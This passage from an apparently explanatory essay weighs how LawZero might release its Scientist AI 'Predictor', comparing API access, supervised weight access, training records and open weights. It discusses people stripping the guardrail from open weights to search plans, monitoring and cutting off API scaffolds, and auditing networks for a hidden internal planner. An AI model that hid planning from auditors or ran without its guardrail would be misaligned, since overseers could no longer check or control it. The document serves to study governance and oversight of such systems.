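Papers alone probably make little difference while a large Predictor costs billions to train. Open weights for a strong Predictor would remove that cost for everyone except LawZero. Anyone who downloaded them could attach a scaffold, leave out the guardrail, and search through as many plans as their hardware allowed. They could also retrain the network with rewards. LawZero could not take the weights back if someone discovered a dangerous use.

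The plan for an agentic Scientist AI would make reuse even riskier. If a network is trained to propose actions as well as evaluate them, its users wouldn't need to build their own policy, and they could keep the network's policy while discarding its evaluations.

Releasing small models would offer a much better balance of benefit and risk. If LawZero released the small models it trains from scratch, outsiders could test the theory behind the Predictor on networks too weak to run a dangerous agent. LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. People can already build agents from those models, so publishing the modified versions would add little risk unless the fine-tuning made them considerably more capable.

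A large new collection of robot recordings might matter more to LeCun's side than another encoder trained on ordinary video. A shortage of such recordings limited RoboJEPA. Better goal-free models can't relieve that shortage, but a company would if it shared thousands of hours of varied recordings from its factories.

### What outside researchers would lose

Choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing isn't necessary. In his April 2025 talk, Bengio described many levels of access, from sharing a model's training code and data to keeping it completely closed. For a strong Predictor, the main options might work as follows:

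| Access | What outsiders could check | What an agent builder would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions over the internet, with a daily limit | Whether the probabilities are accurate and consistent | Answers for a scaffold, which LawZero could monitor and cut off |
| Supervised work with the weights on LawZero's computers | Whether the network's internal activity shows signs of planning | Little, as long as the weights stay there |
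| Training code, data and records, without the weights | Whether consequences influenced training | The method, but at the full cost of training |
| Open weights | Anything about the finished network, without asking permission | The complete network, with no limit on its use |

Being able to send the model questions would be enough to run several of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose, such as comparing its answers for a statement and its translation. A daily limit on questions would also make large searches impractical. At 1,000 questions a day, a search as large as V-JEPA 2-AC's would take eight days per movement.

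The same limit would slow down an honest researcher. To confirm with 95% confidence that the guardrail wrongly approves fewer than one harmful plan in a million, a researcher would need about three million answers, even if the guardrail made no mistakes. Collecting them under the limit would take more than eight years. LawZero could give trusted researchers a higher limit, but it would then be choosing who may check its claims.

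Some tests need the network itself. A researcher looking for a hidden planner would want to examine the network's internal activity and alter parts of it. LawZero's researchers could do this with Llama, Olmo and Qwen models because other organisations had published the weights. Estimating how common dangerous Predictors are at a given training error would take more than access to one network, since researchers would have to train many and compare them.

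Consequence-invariance is a property of the training process, so even open weights would leave out the most important evidence for it. Suppose a laboratory trained ten versions and kept the one whose answers had produced the most useful results for customers. Outsiders could not tell from the weights whether the laboratory had chosen that version for those results or for its accuracy on old records. They would need the training data, the code, and a record of why the laboratory kept that version.

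*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, identifies 16 technical problems with managing the risks of open-weight models and argues that solving them requires openness about research methods and evaluations as well as weights. LawZero already promises that people will be able to audit Scientist AI's predictions. Publishing the training records would let them audit the training process too, but it would also show a well-funded competitor how to train its own Predictor.
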